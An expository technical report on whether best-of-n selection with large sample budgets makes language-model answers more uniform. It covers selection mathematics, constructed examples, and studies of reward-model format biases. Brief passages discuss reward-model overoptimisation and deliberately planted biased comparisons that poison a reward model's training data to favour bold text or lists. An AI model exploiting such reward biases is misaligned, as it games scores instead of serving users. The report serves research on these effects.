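# Loss of Output Diversity under Best-of-n Selection with Large Sample Budgets

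## Best-of-n selection and the claim that it makes answers alike

Best-of-n selection is a method for getting better answers from a language model without retraining it. The model generates n answers to one prompt, a second model, called the *reward model*, scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. The reward model is trained on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The number of answers, n, is the *sample budget*. The model that generates them is the *base model* in this report, even if its developers have already tuned it on human preferences. Some authors call the procedure reranking or rejection sampling, though the latter term now often refers to a way of choosing training data.

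Best-of-n selection keeps only one of n answers, and it applies the same standard each time. This raises the suspicion that the selected answers become more alike in structure, phrasing and stance as n rises. Whether they do depends on what the scores reward and how strongly a given n selects for it.

### Where the scores come from

Most people find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to write a perfect one, so developers collect comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model gave only the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The human rater preferred the longer reply, which was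 more up to date, fuller and more cautious. The rater's choice does not record which of these qualities led to the preference.

To turn many such choices into a scorer, a developer typically takes a pretrained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the weights until the numbers predict the choices. The Bradley-Terry formula links the two. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, then

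P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores predict that raters will choose answers A and B equally often. A score for A that is 1 point higher than B's predicts that raters will choose A 73% of the time, and a score 2 points higher predicts 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction.

A reward model predicts human preferences only roughly. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained one on about 64,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. It agreed with the human choice on 75.8% of pairs of Reddit summaries and 71.6% of pairs of news summaries. Part of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the raters, which no reward model could remove.

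### One prompt, worked through

In an invented example with n = 4, a user asks, "Should I repaint my kitchen before I sell my flat?" The base model chooses its words partly at random, so four runs give four different answers. A one-line "no" scores −0.4, an anecdote about a neighbour's sale scores 0.3, and a paragraph weighing the cost against the likely price scores 1.1. The fourth answer gives the paragraph's advice as a bulleted list, with a heading and an offer of further help, and scores 1.9. The user sees only the list because it has the highest score.

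By the Bradley-Terry formula, the list's lead of 0.8 over the paragraph means that raters would choose the list about 69% of the time. Best-of-n selection returns the list from this pool every time, even though nearly a third of raters would prefer the paragraph.

Best-of-n is still a random process, because a second run draws four new candidates and may well return a different answer. A single answer has no variety to measure, so claims about diversity are about the answers returned over many runs or many prompts.

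### How selection differs from RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, puts the same kind of reward model to a different use. The developer trains the language model itself, adjusting its weights so that its answers score well, and usually subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. In symbols, training seeks the highest average value of

r(answer) − τ × (KL divergence from the starting model),

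where τ sets the strength of the penalty.

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over answers drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each answer's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so an answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

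RLHF changes the model's weights, and the user gets one answer from the changed model. Best-of-n leaves the weights unchanged and chooses among answers the base model has written, so it cannot return anything the base model would never produce. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *BOND* that a developer runs RLHF once, in training, whereas best-of-n takes roughly n times as much compute as a single answer at every query. A developer can also apply best-of-n to a model that has already been through RLHF.

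### What a large sample budget does

Published experiments mostly draw few candidates. Kirk and colleagues used 16, which they considered a good balance between performance and compute. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026), a study of image generation, reports results for budgets of two, four and six. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used much larger budgets in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), going up to 1,000 and then running one experiment up to 60,000 to check their predictions. By these standards, a large sample budget begins somewhere in the hundreds.

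KL divergence gives a way to put a number on the pressure that each budget applies. The usual formula for the distance between the best-of-n answers and the base model's own is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the base model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, u has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the result.

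| Sample budget n | KL by the formula, in nats | Average share of the base model's answers that would outscore the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 33% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 5.9% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 0.39% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.10% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.0017% |

For years researchers treated the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. It is exact when no two draws can tie in score, and drawing the same answer twice counts as a tie. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Selection can at most return the better output every time, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is a good approximation when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far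 below 1. At n = 1,000, this means that every answer should have a probability far below one in a million, which is easily true for a page of prose but not for a yes-or-no answer.

Selection pressure grows slowly with the sample budget. Each doubling of the number of candidates doubles the sampling compute but adds less than 0.7 nats, and going from 1,000 candidates to 60,000 adds only about four. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as searching very locally around the starting model.

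Despite that slow growth, best-of-n can still change answers a great deal, because, as Gao and colleagues also note, a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL. If one in ten of the base model's answers is a bulleted list, making every answer a bulleted list and changing nothing else gives a KL of log 10, the same 2.3 nats as before. The formula passes that figure at n = 27. A modest budget therefore allows enough KL, in principle, to make a fairly common format universal. This happens only if the reward model consistently scores that format above the rest, which the KL figure does not measure.

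### Where best-of-n is in use

In 2023 Kirk and colleagues wrote that best-of-n was generally not used in practice because of the computation it required. Since then researchers have become very interested in using more computation when answering, and *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Frauen, 2026) describes best-of-n as a common method. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) traces the standard form to Cobbe and colleagues, who generated many solutions to a mathematics problem and ranked them with a learned verifier. In mathematics and programming, the scorer often estimates correctness instead of human preference. Drawing more samples there raises the chance that at least one is right, though the scorer still has to pick it out. Open-ended requests, such as those for advice or a story, have no such check, and variety matters most for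 them.

Developers use the same procedure to choose training data, usually calling it rejection sampling. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nathan Lambert describes generating several completions for each prompt, ranking them with a reward model, and fine-tuning the starting model on the top ones. In the Manning edition, he places the technique among the most widely used and least documented in preference fine-tuning. Sessa and colleagues train a model to reproduce the whole best-of-n distribution, so that it needs only one sample per prompt instead of many. In both cases, if selection made the chosen answers less varied, training would tend to make the model's own answers less varied too, even when no one runs best-of-n.

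The remaining large use of best-of-n is image generation. A diffusion model, the usual kind of image generator, starts from random noise and refines it into a picture, so different noise gives different pictures. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) includes a method called random search, which is best-of-n: it draws many starting noises, generates an image from each, and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. Results from images can suggest what to look for in text, but an image scorer's biases may differ from those of a reward model for language.

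### Three questions in one claim

The claim that best-of-n makes answers alike runs together three questions, and evidence on one of them may settle nothing about the others.

*Per-prompt diversity* is how much repeated answers to the same prompt differ. Kirk and colleagues measure it by drawing 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scoring the variety within each set of 16, and averaging over the prompts. For best-of-n, each of the 16 answers would have to be selected from its own pool, so a budget of 1,000 would require 16,000 candidates per prompt. Few measurements exist, partly because they require so many candidates.

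*Cross-prompt diversity* is the relevant measure of whether answers to different prompts share a *template*, meaning a recurring format, phrasing or stance. Kirk and colleagues calculate it by taking one answer from each prompt and scoring how varied the collection is.

A system's answers can be alike within each prompt but varied across prompts, or the reverse. For example, a system might answer every request for an autumn poem with the same sonnet and every request for a quick dinner with the same lentil recipe. Its per-prompt diversity is zero, yet a user who asks for each once would notice nothing odd. Another system might write a new poem and find a new recipe each time, but open every reply with a compliment on the request and close it with an offer to adjust the result.

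Sameness of either kind is often not a fault. A question about the boiling point of water should get the same answer on every run, and if numbered steps make instructions easier to follow, they should appear under many prompts. Sameness becomes a problem when it comes from *exploitation*, where selection favours features that the reward model scores above their worth to the people whose preferences it is meant to represent. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger n can make such scoring errors easier to find. Continued selection pressure can lead to *overoptimisation*, where the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Telling exploitation from improvement requires an independent judge, human or model, that took no part in the selection and does not share the reward model's training data. When the same model selects and evaluates images, its biases can raise the scores with no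 real gain in quality, as *Flash-BoN* (2026), a study of image generation, illustrates.

Even an accurate reward model can serve some people badly. The kitchen example assumes that the scores correctly predict raters' choices, yet the 31% who would have preferred the paragraph still get the list. Kirk and colleagues also point to uses that need variety, such as writing stories or red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. For these uses, getting the same answer repeatedly is a poor result even if the answer is excellent.

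There is little direct evidence on whether best-of-n selection makes answers alike. Kirk and colleagues found no clear loss of cross-prompt diversity with best-of-16 on a summarisation task, but their per-prompt results cover only RLHF and ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tests whether reward-guided selection reduces diversity, using the variety of words across a whole dataset as its measure. It finds no systematic loss, but at n = 2 and on models whose output carries a hidden statistical watermark. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 candidates but tracked reward scores, not how similar the answers were. For text at budgets in the hundreds or thousands, the argument has to rely on the mathematics of selection and on inference from image models and from training.

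## Uniformity among repeated answers to one prompt

The chance that two best-of-n runs on the same prompt return different answers depends on how the reward model ranks the base model's possible answers. For short answers, elementary probability gives the exact figure. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so it is more useful to examine which kinds of long answer best-of-n repeatedly selects.

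### Which answers selection favours

Let F be an answer's quantile, the share of the base model's draws that score no higher. The best of n candidates falls at or below quantile F only when all n do, which happens with probability F^n. Differentiating F^n gives the density n·F^(n−1), which is also behind the KL formula, while a single draw has density 1. Best-of-n therefore multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile F by about n·F^(n−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) contains the same expression. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) use it to study image generators.

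With 16 candidates, an answer near the very top becomes almost 16 times as likely as before. An answer at the 83rd percentile keeps its old probability, and the median answer becomes about 2,000 times rarer. With 1,000 candidates, only the top 0.7% of answers become more likely.

The selected answer's quantile averages n/(n+1). If one more answer is drawn after the selection, each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the new answer beats the selected one with probability 1/(n+1), the share tabulated in the previous section. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-n can beat a fresh answer from the base model at most n/(n+1) of the time.

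Solving F^n = 0.05 gives F ≈ 1 − 3/n, so 95% of the winners come from roughly the top 3/n of the base model's answers. That means the top 17% at n = 16, the top 0.3% at n = 1,000 and the top 0.005% at n = 60,000.

Sessa and colleagues point out that changing the scores doesn't affect which answer best-of-n selects, as long as their order stays the same. They also note that running best-of-n on answers that are themselves best-of-n winners amounts to best-of-n². If a developer trained a model to reproduce best-of-32 perfectly and then ran best-of-32 on it with the same reward model, users would get best-of-1,024.

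The multiplier n·F^(n−1) is an approximation that works when each answer is rare. When answers can repeat, an exact formula replaces it. An answer wins if no candidate scores higher and at least one candidate is that answer, so its probability of winning is

F^n − G^n,

where G is the share of draws that score strictly lower. Beirami and colleagues derive this formula, and Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, build a training method on it. If several different answers share a score, the formula gives the chance that one of them wins. A random choice among the tied candidates then leaves those answers in the same proportions as in the base model.

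### Diversity can rise before it falls

In a constructed example, the base model gives one dull answer 90% of the time. The other 10% of the time, it gives one of 100 better answers, each with a probability of 0.1% and its own score. A simple measure of per-prompt diversity is the chance that two runs return the same answer, which is the sum of the squares of each answer's probability of being selected.

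| Sample budget n | Dull answer wins | Best answer wins | Chance that two runs match | KL divergence from the base model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1% | 0.81 | 0 |
| 16 | 19% | 1.6% | 0.04 | 1.5 |
| 32 | 3.4% | 3.2% | 0.02 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 0.1% | 6.2% | 0.03 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | about 0 | 63% | 0.46 | 5.9 |
| 10,000 | about 0 | over 99.9% | nearly 1 | 6.9 |

A small budget mostly removes the dull answer. Once a pool contains one of the better answers, selection rejects the dull one, and which better answer it returns is largely luck. Variety peaks at about n = 29, where two runs match only 1.7% of the time. With larger budgets, most pools contain several better answers, and selection starts to separate them by score. At about n = 2,250 the system is again as repetitive as the base model, and by n = 10,000 it returns the top answer almost every time.

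In this example, repeated best-of-n runs return more varied answers than the base model at every budget from 2 to about 2,250. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* asserts that best-of-n reduces variety within a single prompt "by definition", but the example shows that this is true only of a single run, which turns n candidates into one answer.

This result occurs in the example because the base model's most common answer, the dull one, scores badly. If it scored highest instead, best-of-2 would already return it 99% of the time, and diversity would fall from the start. A model already tuned on human preferences may be closer to this second case, since its most common answers are more likely to score highly under a similar reward model.

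The table's last column rises throughout, even while the chance that two answers match is falling. The base model's answers were nearly all the same, so moving away from it at first increased variety.

The formula for KL divergence also does not depend on what the answers contain. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves the bound by replacing the rewards with standard exponential random variables, which leaves a bound that depends only on n. If no answers tie in reward, best-of-1,000 has the same KL divergence whether the top 0.3% of answers contains a hundred different ideas or a hundred wordings of one idea.

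*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) argues that a model trained with RLHF can have a small KL divergence from the model it started from and still concentrate on a narrow set of high-scoring answers.

### Long answers

Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. If a particular page of prose has a probability of one in 10^50, its probability stays below one in 10^45 even with 60,000 candidates. Two runs will practically never return the same page, so a test for exact repeats would detect no loss of diversity at any feasible sample budget.

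The returned answers can still become alike. Suppose we sort a base model's answers into kinds, such as lists and essays, or answers for and against a proposal. Each kind's share of the winners is the average of its share at each score quantile F, weighted by n·F^(n−1). At n = 1,000, nearly all of that weight falls on the top 0.3% of answers. If many kinds reach that level in similar numbers, the returned answers stay varied. If only one kind does, nearly all the returned answers will be of that kind, however varied the rest of the base model's output is.

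The typical answer is therefore a poor guide to what best-of-n selection returns with a large budget. Wang and Ying found that reinforcement learning raised an image generator's average score on a test of complicated scenes from 0.18 to 0.24. But when they took the best of 128 images, the generator did better without this training, scoring 0.69 against 0.67.

The kitchen question from the previous section shows how the mix of kinds can change. Suppose that half the base model's replies give direct advice and half tell an anecdote. The scores for advice follow a normal curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Anecdotes are worse on average but more variable, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Anecdotes then make up these shares of the selected replies:

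| Sample budget n | Share of winners that are anecdotes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 39% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 54% |
| 1,000 | 78% |
| 10,000 | 94% |

Advice wins more often at small budgets because its average score is higher. At large budgets, only answers with exceptional scores win, and the other kind of answer, whose scores vary more, produces more of them. The two kinds win equally often at n = 1 and again at about n = 70. Beyond that, the mix of winning answers becomes steadily less varied.

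Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse the same competition between right and wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems. If scores are normally distributed, the group with the wider spread eventually supplies every selected answer, whatever the averages. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average does. Both groups continue to supply selected answers only if their distributions are identical, which Yano and colleagues expect to be very rare.

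They also estimate the budget at which the more variable group catches up:

n* ≈ exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) ).

This estimate is rough, giving about 7 for the kitchen example when the true crossing is near 70. But it does show that the timing is sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. If they differed by 0.25 instead of 0.5, the estimate would rise to about 3,000. Two prompts with similar-looking scores could therefore lose their variety at very different budgets.

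Yano and colleagues tested their theory on real scores, using six reward models and 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings accuracy rose with n and then fell, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that the dominant kind of answer can change as the budget grows. It is weaker evidence about lists, phrasing or stance, because Yano and colleagues sorted answers only into right and wrong, and they leave open-ended tasks to future work.

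Reward scores for a single prompt seem to form distinct groups. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that scores for independently generated answers fell into two roughly normal clusters, with different means and spreads, under all three reward models it used. The published examples show 1,024 responses to each of nine school mathematics problems. If the clusters stayed normal at the highest scores, one of them would supply every winner once n was large enough. But a sample of 1,024 contains only about three answers from the top 0.3%, too few to check the shape of the curve there. One cluster might also contain many formats and lines of argument, so its winners could still differ.

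Other score distributions let a mixture survive indefinitely. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, work out what happens to a kind of answer that makes up a share p of the base model's output. If the highest score it can reach is above what all the other answers can reach, its share of the winners goes to 1. If its ceiling is lower than theirs, its share goes to 0. When the ceilings are equal, the result depends on c, the number of times more likely this kind is than the others to exceed a very high score. As long as c settles to a fixed value as the score rises, the kind's share of the winners approaches

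c·p / (1 − p + c·p).

A kind of answer that starts at 10% and has c = 9 ends up at 50%, and increasing n further does not change that. With normal curves of different widths, c instead tends towards zero or infinity, so one kind takes over. Whether a large budget makes the answers uniform can therefore depend on the shape of the extreme upper tail of the scores, which is the hardest part to measure.

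### Single winners, ties and uninformative scores

If one answer scores above all others and has probability ε, best-of-n returns it with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. This probability reaches 50% when n is about 0.7/ε and 95% when n is about 3/ε. If the top-scoring answer is a single word with a probability of 1%, 300 candidates are enough to make about 95% of the returned answers identical. A particular page of prose is so improbable that no computer could generate enough candidates to produce the same effect.

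Which answer best-of-n selects depends on the reward model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how different reward models score responses to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Their rankings all correlate positively but differ substantially. Two services that used the same base model with different reward models could therefore each converge on a single answer, but not the same one.

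Ties at the top have the opposite effect. Suppose the 100 better answers in the first example all had the same score. Once n is large enough that the system no longer returns the dull answer, it returns each better answer 1% of the time, and two runs match with probability 0.01. That probability is still 0.01 at n = 1,000, compared with 0.46 when the scores differ. A checker that gives 1 to every correct solution of a mathematics problem and 0 to everything else produces such ties, so larger budgets preserve the variety among correct solutions.

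Breaking ties at random preserves the base model's proportions among the tied answers, but a fixed preference, such as always taking the shortest answer, creates a new ranking and reduces diversity again. Reward models for open-ended text give finely graded scores that rarely tie exactly, but a developer can create ties by grouping scores that represent equally good answers, as *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) does for training.

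If the scores are random and unrelated to the answers, every candidate is equally likely to win. Best-of-n then has the same output distribution as the base model at every n, and two runs in the first example would always match with probability 0.81. The same reasoning applies to individual features. If a reward model's scores don't depend on whether a story is set in a city or a village, and the setting is unrelated to anything the model does reward, selection doesn't change the proportion of stories with each setting.

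A reward model that always gives the same text the same score can make answers uniform even if its scores are arbitrary. One short answer will happen to have the top score, and selection with a large enough budget will return it every time. Uniform answers therefore do not show that the scores reflect anything of value.

Most real scores fall between random and perfect. Rakhsha and colleagues illustrate this with a true-or-false question where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, with exponentially distributed noise added to each score. If the base model is right 30% of the time and the noise averages 1, their formula gives a success rate of 54% with an unlimited budget. Halving the noise raises it to 76%. At either noise level, the system still gives each answer some of the time, no matter how many candidates it draws.

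### How varied best-of-n answers are on reasoning problems

Rakhsha and colleagues also measured how best-of-n results vary across runs, which few studies have done. They used questions with a definite final answer, such as multiple-choice mathematics, and counted two responses as the same if they reached the same answer, whatever the reasoning.

Researchers drew 1,400 responses to one mathematics question from Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and scored them with a reward model called ArmoRM. A single response was right 30% of the time. Best-of-n did better, but its success rate stayed below 80% even at large budgets because the scores of right and wrong responses overlapped. Repeated runs would still have produced different final answers.

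About 175 of 500 mathematics questions, more than a third, had a best-of-64 success rate between 10% and 90%, and separate runs on those questions often gave different answers. The number of questions with varied answers may be higher, since a system that is almost always wrong can still alternate between several wrong answers.

Rakhsha and colleagues propose a remedy that gives further evidence of this spread. They choose the conclusion that best-of-n would return most often over many runs, using a close estimate of the best-of-n distribution. This raised accuracy on mathematics questions by 5 to 10 percentage points, depending on the budget. It would have made no difference if best-of-n always returned the same conclusion.

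Their practical version, which estimates the most common winner from a single pool of candidates, beat ordinary best-of-n in 25 of 30 combinations of dataset, language model and reward model. With 128 candidates from Llama-3.1-8B and scores from ArmoRM, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 52% to 63%. With a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, it rose from 55% to 64%. The gain largely disappeared on common-sense questions, possibly because best-of-n was already consistent there or because its most common answer was wrong too often to help.

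For these estimates, the researchers repeatedly drew small pools from one large collection of responses and recorded the winners, rather than generating a new pool for every run. This resampling takes little computation because an exact formula gives each response's chance of winning. With N responses sorted from lowest to highest score, the k-th one wins a pool of size m with probability (k/N)^m − ((k−1)/N)^m.

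The method greatly overstates uniformity when the pools are nearly as large as the collection. At m = N, the single best response appears in at least 63% of the pools and wins every one of them. The error would be extreme for long answers, because resampling would select the same answer most of the time, while fresh runs would almost never repeat it. Rakhsha and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the pools much smaller than the collection. With that approach, a budget of 1,000 would need many thousands of responses per question.

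Their results show that best-of-64 often reaches different conclusions when the same prompt is repeated, at least with small language models and imperfect reward models. They do not show whether the winning responses became more alike in wording or format, since a system could reach different conclusions across runs and still present every answer as the same numbered list.

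## Templates that recur across prompts: format, phrasing and stance

Templates are features that suit almost any request, such as numbered lists, bold text, a cheerful opening or agreement with what the user has just said. If a reward model adds points for a template regardless of the question, selection pushes the answers to every question toward that template. A travel plan and an explanation of inflation then start to follow the same template, even though their content is unrelated.

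### How a fixed bonus spreads a template

A constructed model shows how fast this happens. On every prompt, a tenth of the base model's answers use the template. The other answers' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and using the template adds 0.5. This is a modest preference, since by the Bradley-Terry formula raters would choose the templated version of an otherwise equal answer 62% of the time.

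Write p for the template's share of the base model's answers and b for the bonus. At any score s, the normal curve for templated answers is higher than the curve for the others by a factor of

exp(−(s − b)²/2) / exp(−s²/2) = exp(b·s − b²/2).

Selection looks only at scores, so a winner with score s is as likely to use the template as any other answer with that score. If t is the typical winning score, then

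odds of the template among winners ≈ p/(1 − p) × exp(b·t − b²/2).

With 16 candidates, t is about 1.9. The base odds of 1 to 9 grow by a factor of about 2.3, which gives the template a 20% share. The second column of the table comes from the same model, averaged over all possible winning scores. The other two columns keep the same bonus and standard deviation but change the shape of the score distribution.

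| Sample budget n | Normal scores | Exponential scores | Evenly spread scores with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 16 | 20% | 15% | 29% |
| 256 | 30% | 15% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 34% | 15% | nearly 100% |
| 60,000 | 47% | 15% | nearly 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 54% | 15% | nearly 100% |

With normal scores, the template spreads steadily but slowly, because t grows only about as fast as the square root of 2 log n. With a bonus of 0.5 points, the template appears in half of the winners only at roughly 200,000 candidates. The size of the bonus matters far more than the budget. With a bonus of 1 point, fewer than 100 candidates would be enough.

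Exponential scores have a heavier upper tail, so very high scores are less rare. Above the lowest scores, a bonus of b multiplies the frequency of templated answers by e^b at every level. Drawing more candidates therefore raises the winning score without changing the mix, and the template's share levels off at about 15%. This is the stable mixture that Rakhsha and colleagues' formula describes, with c = e^0.5. When scores have a ceiling, the bonus lifts some templated answers above the highest score other answers can reach, and best-of-n always selects a templated answer once the pool is large enough to contain one of these.

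A template can spread without a score bonus. In the kitchen example, anecdotes scored worse than advice on average but dominated the selected answers at large budgets because their scores varied more. A format that produces both the best and the worst answers could do the same on every prompt where it appears.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a formula that covers all these cases. Let g be 1 for an answer with the template and 0 for one without, and let F be the answer's quantile, as before. Then

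template's share among winners − p = n × Cov(g, F^(n−1)),

where the covariance is over the base model's answers. For a feature that is either present or absent, this equals n·p·(1 − p) times the difference between the average of F^(n−1) with the template and the average without it. At n = 2 the template gains if its answers have the higher average rank. At n = 1,000 it gains only if it is over-represented among the few best-scoring answers, so the direction can reverse as the budget grows, as it did for the anecdotes. The factor p·(1 − p) also means that a template the base model almost never uses, or almost always uses, has little room to move at small budgets.

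### When a spreading template makes answers alike

If two randomly chosen prompts are each run once, the chance that both answers use the template is, in the normal model, the square of the template's share. This chance rises from 1% without selection to 4% at n = 16, 12% at n = 1,000 and nearly 30% at n = 1,000,000. A user who asks many different questions would notice the template more as n grows.

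Yet the collection of answers has become more varied in this respect. Without selection, two random answers match 82% of the time, meaning that both use the template or neither does. At n = 1,000, they match 55% of the time. As a rare template spreads, it adds variety until it appears in half of the answers, and after that it makes the collection more uniform. A template's rising share is evidence of lost cross-prompt diversity only if the template was already common or ends up dominant.

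The other condition is that the bonus is the same for every prompt. For example, a base model might use a list in half its recipes and half its letters of condolence. If lists earn 0.5 points everywhere, then at n = 1,000 about 84% of both the recipes and the letters will be lists, and two answers to random prompts will match in format 73% of the time. If the reward model instead gives 0.5 points to lists in recipes and 0.5 to prose in letters, lists will make up 84% of the recipes but only 16% of the letters. With equal numbers of each, two random answers will match half the time, as they did before selection. Repeated answers to one prompt become equally predictable in both cases, but answers to different prompts become more alike only when the bonus is fixed.

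Real reward models seem to fall between these two cases. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a test from 1,097 tasks. For each task, language models wrote four answers that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. They then wrote a prompt for each answer that made it the best fit of the four. One task is to explain what armed robbery is. A short, formal answer suits a request for a precise legal definition, while a long, casual one suits a safety workshop for teenagers.

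A scorer that ignored these differences between prompts would rank the same answer first all four times and be right once, for 25% accuracy. The best of the 24 reward models that Zhou and Li tested reached 49%. With only two answers to choose from, it was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a scorer that ignored the prompt. So the scores do respond to the style a user asks for, but about half the time an answer in another style ranks first. Some of these errors may be noise, which would not favour any one style across prompts, and the accuracy figures cannot distinguish noise from a consistent preference for one style.

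### Bold text and lists as the sample budget grows

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports the most direct test of a template under best-of-n. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues sampled up to 256 candidates per prompt from Llama-3-8B, a small chat model, using 805 general instructions from AlpacaEval and 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They selected winners with four different reward models and counted how many winners contained bold text or a list.

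One of the four was a baseline, which Zhang and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback comparisons after removing those that contained the formats. They trained the other three on the same data plus a small number of planted comparisons, in which the preferred answer had bold text, a list or, for one model, either. Under all four, bold text and lists became more common as n grew. Under the model with both kinds of planted comparison, the change from n = 1 to n = 256 was:

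| Template | Share at n = 1 | Share at n = 256 | Chance that two random answers match, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 42.8% | 51.9% | 51.0%, 50.1% |
| List | 57.1% | 64.4% | 51.0%, 54.1% |

The last column is calculated from the shares in the same way as in the constructed model. Sampling error on about 2,800 prompts is around one percentage point, so both templates clearly became more common. But this barely changed diversity across prompts. Bold text went from just under half of the answers to just over half, which left the collection as mixed as before. Lists were already in the majority, and their increase made a random pair of answers only three percentage points more likely to match.

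These modest shifts came from a reward model with a very consistent bias. Zhang and colleagues measured the bias separately by taking answers that used a template, removing only the template, and checking which version scored higher. They compared 200 pairs for each template. An unbiased scorer should favour each version about half the time. The reward model with both planted biases scored the bold version higher in 83% of pairs and the list version higher in 80%.

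The two results are consistent because a matched pair differs only in format, so even a very small bonus can decide nearly every comparison. In a pool of 256 real candidates, the answers also differ in content, length and accuracy, and those differences can outweigh the bonus. If we assume normally distributed scores and the same bonus on every prompt, the measured shifts correspond to bonuses of about 0.13 standard deviations for bold text and 0.11 for lists. A format's frequency would barely change on prompts where the model nearly always or never uses it, so the bonus could be larger on prompts where the model uses it only some of the time.

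Under the same assumptions, the shares at a budget of 60,000 would be 57% for bold text and 68% for lists. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data and depend on the shape of the upper tail of the score distribution. If scores have a ceiling, the formats could become universal, and if the tails are exponential, their shares would already have levelled off.

Very few biased comparisons are enough to create such a preference. The baseline reward model scored the list higher in 51% of matched pairs, which is about chance. When Zhang and colleagues added planted comparisons amounting to 0.14% of the training set, or about 100 of 71,600 pairs, the figure rose to 71.5%. With 0.7%, or about 500 pairs, it reached 77.5%. For bold text, the figure rose from 57.5% to only 61% with 0.14%, but reached 88% with 0.7%. Ordinary preference data may well contain a bias of this size by accident, since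 both human raters and GPT-4, which many developers have used as a judge, chose answers with these formats more often in the datasets Zhang and colleagues examined.

The baseline showed almost no preference for lists in matched pairs, yet lists still became more common among its winners. The most likely explanation is that lists tend to occur with something else the scores reward, such as length or thoroughness. A template can therefore spread even if it does not itself raise the score, and removing its bonus would not necessarily stop it. Whether such a template is worth having depends on what it occurs with, which cannot be determined by counting lists.

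Length is the most familiar feature that tends to accompany preferred answers. In 50,000 comparisons from a public chatbot arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. *BiasReducer* (2026), which edits reward models to remove biases, measures word counts and the share of needlessly wordy answers at budgets of 16, 64 and 256 samples.

### Which template wins depends on the reward model

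Zhang and colleagues also ran the matched-pair test on published reward models. The table shows the share of pairs in which the version with the template scored higher, for three models trained to output scores. An affirmative opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here are five countries".

| Reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
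| ArmoRM | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 34.5% | 27% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 28.5% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 30.5% |

All three models favour bold text, but they differ on the other features, sometimes in direction. For example, selection with FsfairX should make links more common, while selection with ArmoRM should make them rarer. Selection may not make answers more cheerful, since all three models gave lower scores to most answers with exclamation marks, and two of the three gave lower scores to the affirmative opening. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how phrasing changes with n, so the effect of a large budget on phrasing is a prediction from these pairs. The list column shows that retraining a scorer to remove some biases can leave another one stronger. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to remove other biases, and it prefers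 lists more strongly than FsfairX does.

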